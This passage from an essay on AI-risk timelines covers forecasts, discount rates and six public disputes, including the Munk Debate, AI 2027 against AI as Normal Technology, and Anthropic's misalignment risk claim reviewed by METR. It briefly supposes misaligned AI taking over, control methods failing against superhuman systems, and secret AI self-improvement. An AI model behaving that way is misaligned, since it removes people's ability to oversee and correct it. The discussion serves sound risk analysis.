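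Toby Ord makes a similar argument about much nearer dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). People in the field say someone has "short timelines" if they expect advanced AI soon and "long timelines" if they expect it late. Ord thinks nearly everyone should instead spread their probability over a wide range of dates, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. Many of those people already give wide ranges.

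One of Ord's examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading figure among people with short timelines. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance of it happening by then, his median is 2030, and he sees at least a 10% chance of it coming after 2050. Ord forecasts a different milestone, AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

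Ord suspects that a substantial part of the disagreement about dates comes from people describing different parts of similar probability distributions. On his own distribution, a worried person is right to say that AI could transform the world in just a few years, and a more conservative person is right to say that it will more likely take ten or twenty. The first is describing the early tail, where the world would be least prepared, and the second is describing the most likely dates.

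He warns policymakers against treating uncertainty as permission to pick whichever date they like. That would be like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as though it won't. He also thinks they can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events are upon us, when there will only be time for hasty responses.

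Ord wants governments and academics to do more to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, but he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slower projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of coming first, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. New research fields can pay off even more. When Ord first met Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. That is some evidence against Ng's view that early work couldn't be productive, though a field can grow without making AI safer.

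However, safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after they accounted for AI timelines.

The words "short" and "long" have also changed their meaning, as Ord explains by citing an essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner:

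| | Before ChatGPT | Now |
|---|---|---|
| "Short timelines" | 10–20 years | Within about 5 years |
| "Long timelines" | No sign of AGI in the next 30 years, if it comes this century | 10–20 years |

People with long timelines used to say that any work on controlling advanced AI was premature. People with short timelines thought work should start at once, because AGI might be only 10 or 20 years away and preparation could take that long. Today, people who expect AGI in 10 or 20 years are said to have "long timelines", though the same forecast was once a reason to start immediately.

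Ord's example of someone with long timelines is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045. If safety work did take 15 years and began at the end of 2026, it would finish only three or four years before that.

### Important, but not more valuable today

The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked about importance and urgency separately. Respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will follow people's instructions literally, even when the result isn't what they wanted. Grace and colleagues report that 41% called this a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The 2016 survey had similar results. According to AI Impacts, two-thirds of researchers thought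 the problem at least moderately important, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems.

Distance would explain this pattern, but the survey had no question about respondents' reasons. They might think, like Ng in 2015, that nobody can make progress yet, or that enough people are already working on the problem. In 2023, 57% also said the problem was harder than others in AI. Its difficulty could make an hour's work on it less productive, but by the lead-time argument it is also a reason to start sooner, because hard problems usually take longer.

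In the same survey, 70% said society should give AI safety research more priority than it does, up from 49% in 2016. They could say this without ranking Russell's problem above others, because the question used current support as the baseline and defined safety research broadly enough to include making AI systems easier to interpret.

### Does a later death count for less?

Someone might also wait because they think a later harm matters less, even if it is certain to come. Economists express this with a discount rate. At a yearly rate r, a harm t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ of the same harm today. At 3%, a harm 50 years away counts for 1/1.03⁵⁰, or about 23%, of the same harm today.

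| Yearly rate | 10 years away | 50 years away | 100 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 74% | 23% | 5% |
| 1% | 91% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A standard formula, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, splits the rate into parts:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference, the discount applied to a benefit only because it comes later. With δ at 1%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 3%.

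The ηg part makes sense for money, because an extra £100 will probably mean less to our richer descendants than it does to us. It is hard to see why it should apply to deaths, since being richer doesn't make dying any less bad. That leaves δ, which Ramsey called "ethically indefensible" in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). If we used it to discount lives at 3% a year, one death today would outweigh 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

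There are also arguments for discounting future lives. Future people may never exist, for reasons unrelated to AI, and the *Stern Review* on climate change (2006) used a discount rate of 0.1% a year to allow for that. Many people also feel that they owe more to their own children and contemporaries than to strangers centuries away. And discounting money but not lives leads to a paradox, which Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described in 1983. At 3% interest, $1 million becomes $4.4 million in 50 years and could then save more lives, so it seems better to wait. The same reasoning will apply in 50 years, so nobody ever spends the money. Discounting lives at the same rate removes the paradox. But the paradox also assumes that saving a life will cost no more later, which is a poor assumption for a danger with a deadline, because money still unspent when the catastrophe happens will have saved nobody.

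Discounting does little to justify ignoring AI risk. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe in 50 years and discounts at 3% a year should treat it like a 2.3% chance today, which is still very large. If the catastrophe would come in ten years, they should be roughly three-quarters as worried as someone who doesn't discount.

Discounting matters far more to estimates of how bad extinction would be. If every future year were equally good, a 3% annual discount rate would put about 95% of the future's value into the next hundred years. The many generations who would never be born after an extinction would then hardly count, and a disaster that killed everyone would count as only somewhat worse than one that killed nearly everyone.

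### Present harms and future ones

Another argument for waiting is that distant dangers take attention away from current ones. Ng made this argument too in 2017, when he said that hype about evil AI was being used to cover up the more serious problem of job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). More recently, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warned in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that focusing on extinction in the distant future may keep us from dealing with the harm AI does to society today.

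In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) collect several such reactions to a 2023 statement that called extinction risk from AI a global priority. The law professor Ryan Calo wanted people to spend their time on privacy, bias and environmental damage, because these are actually happening. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited.

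Sætra and Danaher reply that companies routinely manage near and distant risks together. A chemical manufacturer has to prevent spills this year and prepare for a time when its carbon-heavy business can no longer continue. They suggest placing AI risks on a chart by likelihood and impact, then responding to each in proportion. A company can take a risk seriously and still decide to tolerate it for now. This is sensible, but they call runaway AI unlikely in their example without giving a period, and "unlikely by 2030" and "unlikely by 2100" would call for different responses. They also accept that a chart won't persuade critics who think that choosing which risks to discuss is itself a political act.

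The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

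AI researchers can also worry about both present and distant dangers. In the 2023 survey, 86% said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. More than 30% said the same of each of the other ten scenarios, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias or misinformation. They don't answer Riedl, because a research grant spent on one problem is unavailable for the other, even if people worry about both. Testing whether the two problems compete in this way would mean tracking budgets and legislators' time. The two sides may sometimes want to use these for the same thing. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as measures that both could support.

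## Do public disputes about AI risk come down to dates?

Survey respondents all answer the same question about a set outcome and date, but people in a public argument choose their own. They can therefore differ in period, arrival date, conditional risk and priority within a single conversation. Six disputes from 2023 to 2026 give some idea of how much disagreement would remain if the dates were clear.

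It is easy to read whatever you like into an argument, so it helps to fix a rule first and ask the same four questions every time:

- Did each side give a date or period, both for the arrival of the AI and for the harm? A year, a number of years or a probability by some year counts. "Soon" and "the foreseeable future" don't.
- Did both sides mean the same outcome?
- What would they still dispute if they all accepted the same dates?
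- Which of the four kinds of difference does the dispute contain?

A dispute contains a difference of period if part of it disappears once both sides discuss the same period. It contains a difference of arrival date if the two sides' medians are at least five years apart, if their probabilities for the same year are at least 20 percentage points apart, or if one side expects the AI within a stated period and the other doesn't expect it in the foreseeable future. It contains a difference of conditional risk if the sides would still disagree about the danger after assuming that the AI exists. It contains a difference of priority if someone argues against giving attention or money to the danger now for a reason other than its being unlikely.

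One dispute can contain several of these. The thresholds of five years and 20 points are arbitrary, but changing them slightly wouldn't affect any of the results.

### A motion with no date

On 22 June 2023, four scientists in Toronto debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio argued for it. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it. The motion, quoted in full in Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), does not specify a time period. "Poses" could mean that the research is dangerous now or that it will lead to something dangerous one day.

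The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four just before they went on stage, and The Hub published the transcript. Tegmark called the danger "very imminent" and said many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even one. Bengio said he didn't know when it would come, but he would worry even if it were 20 years away, because preparing takes time. He wanted work to start whether it was three years away or thirty.

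LeCun gave no date for human-level AI and said only that machines wouldn't be taking over "anytime soon". He did bet that the current kind of language model would disappear within five years, which people can check in 2028. Mitchell was talking about the "near future" and about current systems, which she thought had no desires or agency of their own. She said she couldn't possibly answer a question about AI in 500 years' time.

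So Mitchell's "no" covered a shorter period than the motion did. She had no view on the next 500 years, which means she couldn't really disagree with someone who thinks AI will be a threat at some point in that time. That part of the dispute comes down to dates, but she also had reasons that don't depend on them. She thought society's many layers of institutions and technology would protect it from a sudden shock.

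LeCun's case is different because his objection applies at any date. By his account, Geoffrey Hinton became worried after deciding that human-level AI was perhaps 20 years away rather than 50 or 100. LeCun said that he and others had been thinking about such machines for a long time and didn't accept that an intelligent system would want to dominate anyone. He said engineers would build AI to be subservient, as they had learned to build safe turbojets, and wouldn't build it if they couldn't make it safe.

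*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (Karl von Wendt, 2023) tabulates the positions the four debaters took on stage. Bengio thought superintelligence might come in 5–20 years. LeCun thought it was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were still missing. Mitchell thought it was not possible in the foreseeable future, so she and LeCun, the two sceptics, argued the same side for quite different reasons.

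If the motion had ended with "by 2043", the far end of Bengio's range, Mitchell could have answered that no such AI would exist by then, while LeCun would still have had to argue that such AI would be safe. If the motion had ended with "by 2523", Mitchell would, by her own account, have had no answer, but LeCun would have had no reason to change sides.

The audience could only vote yes or no, so the results don't show whether the people who voted no agreed with LeCun or with Mitchell. According to the final tally, 67% supported the motion before the debate and 64% afterwards, though the voting system broke down and the second vote was held by email.

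The debaters also had different outcomes in mind. Griffiths defined an existential risk as the end of human civilisation or a setback from which it never recovers. Mitchell described it as something that would essentially kill off all of humanity. Tegmark included a future in which companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions outcompete those that don't, until people no longer control anything. When Griffiths put this scenario to Mitchell, she rejected it too, but again only for the near future.

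Even with a date, the audience wouldn't have known how large a risk they were voting on. *Munk Debate on AI*, a later commentary, quotes Tegmark's remark that "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" beside LeCun's description of the risk as negligible, and both can be true. Von Wendt recalled that LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. That number also needs a time period. If it is yearly, the risk over a century is about one in a million.

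These quantities are easy to confuse, even for someone who followed the debate closely and agreed with Bengio, as von Wendt did. After the debate, von Wendt's table first listed Bengio as giving a 10–50% chance of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected this in the comments. The figure was the chance of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop. With Clara's conditional risk of 20%, it would mean a 2–10% chance of catastrophe.

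Under the rule, the Munk Debate contains all four kinds of difference. The difference of priority comes from Mitchell, who argued that talk of extinction distracts from the risks AI already poses. LeCun's dispute with Bengio and Tegmark, though, is almost entirely about conditional risk.

### Normal until when?

The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* both came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts gradual change of the kind that electricity and the internet brought.

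That July, some authors from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, found none. They then wrote a joint statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Before writing it, they had to agree on what "strong AGI" meant, because people's different uses of the term had caused a lot of confusion. They defined it as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper.

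Both sides then agreed that AI will be a normal technology *before* strong AGI, and that things wouldn't be normal at all if strong AGI came into use within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that in that case their view would have failed or would no longer be useful. So the two sides seemed to conflict partly because their titles described different periods, one the years before strong AGI and the other the years around its arrival.

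The title *AI 2027* also suggests an earlier date than its authors expected. These are the medians for strong AGI that the joint statement gives for three of them:

| Author | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |

They thought strong AGI in 2027 was plausible but faster than they expected. Anyone who argued against the title as a forecast was disputing a date that none of the three had as their median estimate.

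This dispute is about when strong AGI will arrive, although Kapoor and Narayanan gave no date for it. They described it as further off than people can reasonably foresee and plan for. But they also said they expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Strong AGI, by the shared definition, would leave very few such jobs, so they seem committed to a date no earlier than about 2075, which is 40 years after the latest of the other side's medians.

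Narayanan (2026) has since stated the horizon as a condition, arguing in a Seoul keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the normal-technology view is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts improving itself. This is better than "the foreseeable future" because people can watch for a discontinuity. But it doesn't include the probability of one by 2030 or 2050, so it can't be turned into a risk for either date.

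Would the two sides agree if they shared a date? AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the organisation behind *AI 2027*, lists six claims in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay that its writers reject. Each belongs fairly clearly to one of the four kinds of difference:

| Disputed claim | Kind of difference |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists | Arrival date (of its effects) |
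| There are strict "speed limits" to AI progress | Arrival date |
| Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible | Arrival date, if "never" counts as a date |
| People can control AI well enough without aligning it | Conditional risk |
| "Speculative" risks form a category that should get low priority | Priority |
| People shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough | Priority |

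Half of the list is about when advanced AI will arrive or have its effects, or whether it ever will. The list is one side's account of what the other side thinks, so Kapoor and Narayanan might well have written a different one. But the joint statement supports at least one of the entries that isn't about timing. Both sides agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that methods of control other than alignment would help manage the effects of using AI. The *AI 2027* team agreed about weaker systems but expected those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

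That looks like a disagreement about conditional risk, though it may be smaller than it seems. Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI can only develop through long contact with the real world, which would give people time to learn how to control it. If they came to believe it would arrive in 2030, they would have to give up that view and might become less confident that people could control it. Agreeing on a date would therefore probably resolve more of this dispute than of the one between LeCun and Bengio.

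The two sides' priorities also differ less in practice than the last two rows of the table suggest. Both want independent audits, whistleblower protections and governments with enough expertise to track AI. They also agree that a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt it would lead to superintelligence.

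### Two people who differ only about dates

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI published a conversation between two of its staff, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, about why they expected AGI at such different times. They first agreed on a milestone to compare forecasts, economic growth of more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median estimate was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

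They agreed about much else. Both thought AI would change the economy mainly by doing huge amounts of ordinary work. Because very little of the economy consists of paying researchers, both were unconvinced by the popular picture of "a country of geniuses in a data center" making scientific breakthroughs. They closely resemble Clara and Dev, who agree about what AI would do but disagree about when it will exist.

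Erdil expected late dates mainly because AI had gone from hopeless to world-class at competitive programming but had improved much less at carrying out a plan and adjusting it when something went wrong. At the time, Anthropic's model Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game, though it could have given a stuck human player exact instructions.

Erdil suspected that this was no accident. In chess, machines needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. To him, such a wide gap between humans suggests that evolution never made us good at chess. Evolution is more likely to have improved skills that nearly everyone has, such as handling objects, so those should be harder for machines to match.

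Barnett accepted much of this argument but still expected the change to come two or three times sooner. When he pressed Erdil on the difference, they found that it may simply reflect their starting estimates, which both had revised in much the same way in response to the same news. Before looking closely at AI, Erdil would have put 30% annual growth about 200 years away, while Barnett would have put it late in this century.

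Barnett also asked why Erdil didn't "update all the way" now, if he had always changed his mind towards earlier dates. Erdil answered that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to know whether he was biased. He admitted some errors, all in the same direction. In 2023 he had expected AI companies to take about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30–100 billion, and by 2025 he thought they would reach it in 2028 or 2029.

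Even a conversation this careful shows how a date can hide a conditional probability. Barnett put AI capable of producing 30% annual growth 10 to 15 years away, or perhaps less. But his median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would lead to growth that fast. If q is that confidence and growth follows at once, his median for growth is the time T at which

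A(T) × q = 50%

With q at 75%, his median date is when the chance that the AI exists reaches 67%. If q were below 50%, he would have no median date, however soon he expected the AI. Similarly, someone who puts the conditional risk of catastrophe at 20% can't answer "when do you think it will kill us?", because on balance they don't expect it to. They can still give a probability of catastrophe by a certain date, or a date for the AI.

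Under the rule, this dispute is only about arrival dates. That is not very surprising, since Epoch set out to record a conversation about dates.

### What happened when the dates moved closer

Erdil has also argued about dates with Daniel Kokotajlo more than once. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, he, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

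Erdil's date has since come much closer:

| When he gave the estimate | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs | About 2063 |
| 2025 | AI can do any job that could be done remotely | About 2055 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

In three years, Erdil's expected date moved more than two decades earlier, while Kokotajlo's hardly changed. The milestones aren't identical, but if full automation includes physical work, the change in Erdil's forecast is even larger than the table shows.

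The two met again on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November 2026. They agreed about much more than Patel had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

That is a gap of at least 30 points, well over the threshold for a difference of arrival date. But both men thought the difference in probability wasn't huge and didn't affect the main conclusion. They agreed that even at 20% the world needs a plan that makes sense, and that if superintelligence calls for a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. In 2023 a reader could reasonably have thought that someone with Erdil's dates had little reason to hurry. Now the chance he gives to an early arrival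 is enough on its own to make him want preparation. Ord makes the same point about broad timelines.

Patel mentions a second crux, which is how well we should expect AI to treat us once it far exceeds humanity in numbers and thinking power. Part of that question is how much it should reassure us that today's AI mostly seems nice. Agreeing on when such AI will arrive would not settle this, because the disagreement is about conditional risk, the risk if it does arrive.

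It could also easily be the larger of the two. Suppose the danger comes only with an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's probability of one before 2029 can't be more than five times Erdil's, because five times 20% is already 100%. Nothing similar limits the ratio of two people's conditional risks. If one person thought there was a 50% chance that such AI would treat us badly and another thought there was a 1% chance, that would contribute a factor of 50. (Patel's written summary gives neither man's figure, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

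This is about as close as public argument comes to a before-and-after test. The gap between the two men's dates shrank from about 36 years to about 12, and they now agree on much more about what to do, but they still disagree about how future AI will behave. It's only one pair of people, though, and the 2023 dialogue was about timelines, so it doesn't show how much they disagreed about the danger then.

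### Claims that need no arrival date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares declined to give a date in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, it will kill everyone. This is a claim about c, the conditional risk, which they put close to 100%. It doesn't need a value for A(T), so leaving out the date is not a mistake.

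Readers still need a date before they can decide how worried to be about the next ten years. If c is close to 1, the risk by any year is about equal to the chance that superintelligence exists by then. Someone who accepts the whole argument and expects superintelligence in 2090 should think the next ten years are fairly safe.

The condition about methods also works as a kind of time limit. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive late, from techniques nobody has invented yet and after decades of alignment research, could fully agree with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. They could still think that the superintelligence people eventually build will probably be safe, because the claim doesn't cover that future. A disagreement about the arrival date could therefore look like a disagreement about the danger, or the other way round.

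Critics, however, mainly object to the book's reliance on a sudden leap in AI's abilities rather than to the date. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, and the philosopher William MacAskill both complained that it does too little to establish that such a leap will happen. If abilities grow more gradually, people can make mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them before the stakes become fatal. This objection is partly about time, specifically the gap between AI that people can recover from and AI that they can't, but it applies equally whether that gap opens in 2028 or 2058. The two sides therefore differ over the conditional risk, which the objection lowers.

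The sixth dispute is about AI that already exists. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR reviewed the claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training.

Both sides assessed the same models at the same time and gave the same rating, so their dispute is about the future. The phrase "as of July 2026" dates the assessment but doesn't indicate how long the rating will hold, which depends on the reason for it.

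Take two people who both put the risk from current models at 0.1%, for opposite reasons:

| | Chance that the models are capable of a catastrophe | Chance that they cause one if capable | Risk now | Risk once models are certainly capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on limited capabilities | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Relies on safeguards | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the fact that it agrees. If the models are safe because they can't do much harm, the low rating won't apply to more capable ones. If they are safe because alignment training and safeguards work, there is at least some reason to hope that it will. People who agree about the risk in July 2026 can therefore differ by a factor of 50 on the risk from some later model, which is a disagreement about conditional risk. A newspaper reader who takes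 "the risk is low" as a forecast for the next few years is assuming a time period that neither Anthropic nor METR gave.

### Counting the cases

Here are the results for all six:

| Dispute | Date for the AI | Date for the harm | Same outcome | Period | Arrival date | Conditional risk | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munk Debate | Bengio only | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
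| *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* | One side | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Erdil and Barnett | Both | Not at issue | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, and critics | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kokotajlo and Erdil | Both | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic and METR | Not needed | Both, as of July 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

If "partly" counts, conditional risk appears in five of the six disputes, arrival date in four, and period and priority in two each. If only a clear "yes" counts, conditional risk and arrival date appear in four each, priority in one, and period in none. Conditional risk therefore ranks above arrival date only under the looser count, but the count for period is low either way.

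None of the six disputes would have ended if the speakers had said which years they were talking about. Agreeing on when the AI will arrive would end one, between Erdil and Barnett, and would probably settle much of the one between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. It would settle little of the dispute between LeCun and Bengio, and none of the one between Anthropic and METR.

The harm column has the fewest entries. People in several of these disputes gave dates for AI's arrival, but only Anthropic and METR gave a date for the danger, and they were describing the present. A listener who wants to know the risk by 2040 has to combine someone's arrival date with that person's estimate of the risk if AI arrives, which they often haven't given.

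Some of the codes are debatable. If you leave out Mitchell and treat the Munk Debate as LeCun against the other two men, conditional risk is the only clear disagreement left in that debate, and the count for arrival date drops to three disputes out of six. If you decide that Anthropic and METR agree, the count for conditional risk drops to four, or to three on the strict count. A second reader applying the same rule would probably code one or two of the "partly" entries differently.

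A larger problem is that these cases were chosen, so they can't show how often disputes about AI risk depend on dates. They are well-known arguments between articulate people who mostly knew each other's views. Erdil and Kokotajlo each take part in two of them, so the six aren't independent. One was a conversation about timelines from the start, which guaranteed that at least one case would involve different arrival dates. Other choices would have changed the count. The September 2026 argument over extinction would have added a clear case of people mixing up periods, and Etzioni's exchange with Dafoe and Russell ten years earlier would have added one about priority.

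Confusion about time periods could be much more common in ordinary arguments on social media than it is among these six, because someone making a point in one sentence has less room for a date than someone with an hour on a podcast.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic analysis of AI risk debates that would answer this question, though it wouldn't be very hard to do. Researchers could randomly sample the recorded debates and published exchanges from a single year, have two people code each one separately, and report how often the coders agreed. They could also ask the speakers afterwards which period they had in mind and whether a different one would have changed what they said.

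## How can a claim about AI risk state its time horizon?

A claim about AI risk that states its time horizon can fit into one sentence:

If *condition*, the chance that *outcome* happens by *date* is *probability*.

The condition is optional. If any of the other three parts is missing, it's hard to tell whether two people's claims conflict.

A good outcome for such a claim to name is an event that both sides would recognise if it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in its ninth wave, gave an even chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count, because the question covered only initial releases and Anthropic had already released the models. If the wording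 had been looser, forecasters could have argued for years about whether it counted.

A claim about AI risk should give the end of its time horizon as a particular day, because "by 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. In December 2026, the first reading leaves about three years and the second about four. If the risk per year is constant, the longer period carries about a third more risk.

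The condition can be about when AI arrives or about what people do. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. That claim has all four parts, but its outcome is very broad. A catastrophe could be a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, which one bad hurricane can cause, or the collapse of democratic norms. Because the claim is conditional, the experts won't be shown wrong if governments do add safeguards and no catastrophe happens.

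### Rewriting "AI is an existential risk"

Suppose Maya says that AI is an existential risk and Owen says that it isn't. They can rewrite their claims one part at a time:

| Part added | Maya's claim | Owen's claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI is an existential risk | No, it isn't |
| Outcome | AI could kill everyone or permanently take control | No, it couldn't |
| Date | It could do so by the end of 2100 | It won't do so by the end of 2035 |
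| Probability | The chance by the end of 2100 is 19% | The chance by the end of 2035 is 0.2% |
| A shared date | The chance by the end of 2100 is 19% | The chance by the end of 2100 is 8% |
| Condition | If AI can do all computer-based jobs by then, the chance is 20% | If AI can do all computer-based jobs by then, the chance is 10% |

Once they add probabilities, Maya and Owen seem to be 95 times apart. Most of that gap disappears when Owen answers for 2100 as well, which leaves Maya's estimate 2.4 times his. Anna and Ben, who shared every belief, would have had no forecast left to argue about at this point. Maya and Owen do, and their answers for three dates show what it is:

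| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya: chance that the AI exists | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Owen: chance that the AI exists | 2% | 20% | 80% |
| Maya: risk | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| Owen: risk | 0.2% | 2% | 8% |

Maya's estimate of the risk is always a fifth of her probability that the AI exists, and Owen's is a tenth of his. Her estimate of the risk if the AI exists is therefore twice his at every date. The rest of the gap comes from when they expect the AI to arrive, which matters a lot for 2035 and very little for 2100.

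The template doesn't cover priorities, so those need a second sentence. If Owen says "even at 19%, I wouldn't fund any work on this until the AI is ten years away", he and Maya also disagree about priorities, and better forecasts won't resolve that.

### A clear date with an unclear question

Even careful researchers can give a date and still leave readers unsure what the answers mean. In 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They estimated what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Murphy and colleagues first reported the averages of these percentages as probabilities, with a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one.

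But a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. She expects 95% of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and 15% to pick "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her average expected share is

0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

Another expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, expect everyone to vote correctly, and so also answer 23%. Both answers are the best ones under the panel's scoring rule, which penalised squared errors. If the rule had penalised absolute errors, the best answers would have been 15% for the first expert and 0% for the second.

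After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording of its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but nobody knows how many respondents understood the question that way, and one superforecaster who took part said afterwards that he had misread it. The Institute had a good reason for the design, because it wanted to score the forecasts and people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. The question was one of 18, so the problem doesn't undermine the panel's other results.

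By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute was using a better form of question. It asked for the probability that most panellists will agree that AGI exists, and it treated whether AGI will come and when as separate questions. The answer is still a forecast of the panel's opinion, so someone who expects panellists to keep raising their standards should give a lower probability than they would for AGI itself.

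### Surveys

A survey about catastrophe should ask for at least three dates, because a danger that rises and then falls can't show up with fewer. The panel's ninth wave did this, and its median answers for an AI catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 convert into these yearly rates:

| Period | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to the end of 2030 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
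| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

With rapid progress, the rate stays near 0.2% until 2050 and then halves. With slow progress, it more than doubles after 2030 and then falls back, which is what a later transition would produce. With answers for only two dates, readers could have seen the rate rise or fall, but not both. (The conversion is rough because it uses medians.)

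Asking respondents about three dates at once hints that their answers should differ, so some respondents should see only one date, chosen at random. If their answers match those of people who saw all three, the hint did not distort the results.

Surveys should also ask a random half of respondents how likely an event is by a fixed year, ask the other half by what year its probability reaches a fixed level, and report the two halves separately. Strong evidence shows that the format affects forecasts of AI's arrival and can double the number of years. Adamczewski reports that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents asked for probabilities gave a median of 50% for machines being able to replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those asked for dates, about 85% gave 2043 or earlier as the year when the chance would reach 50%. If the format made no difference, that share would be about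 half.

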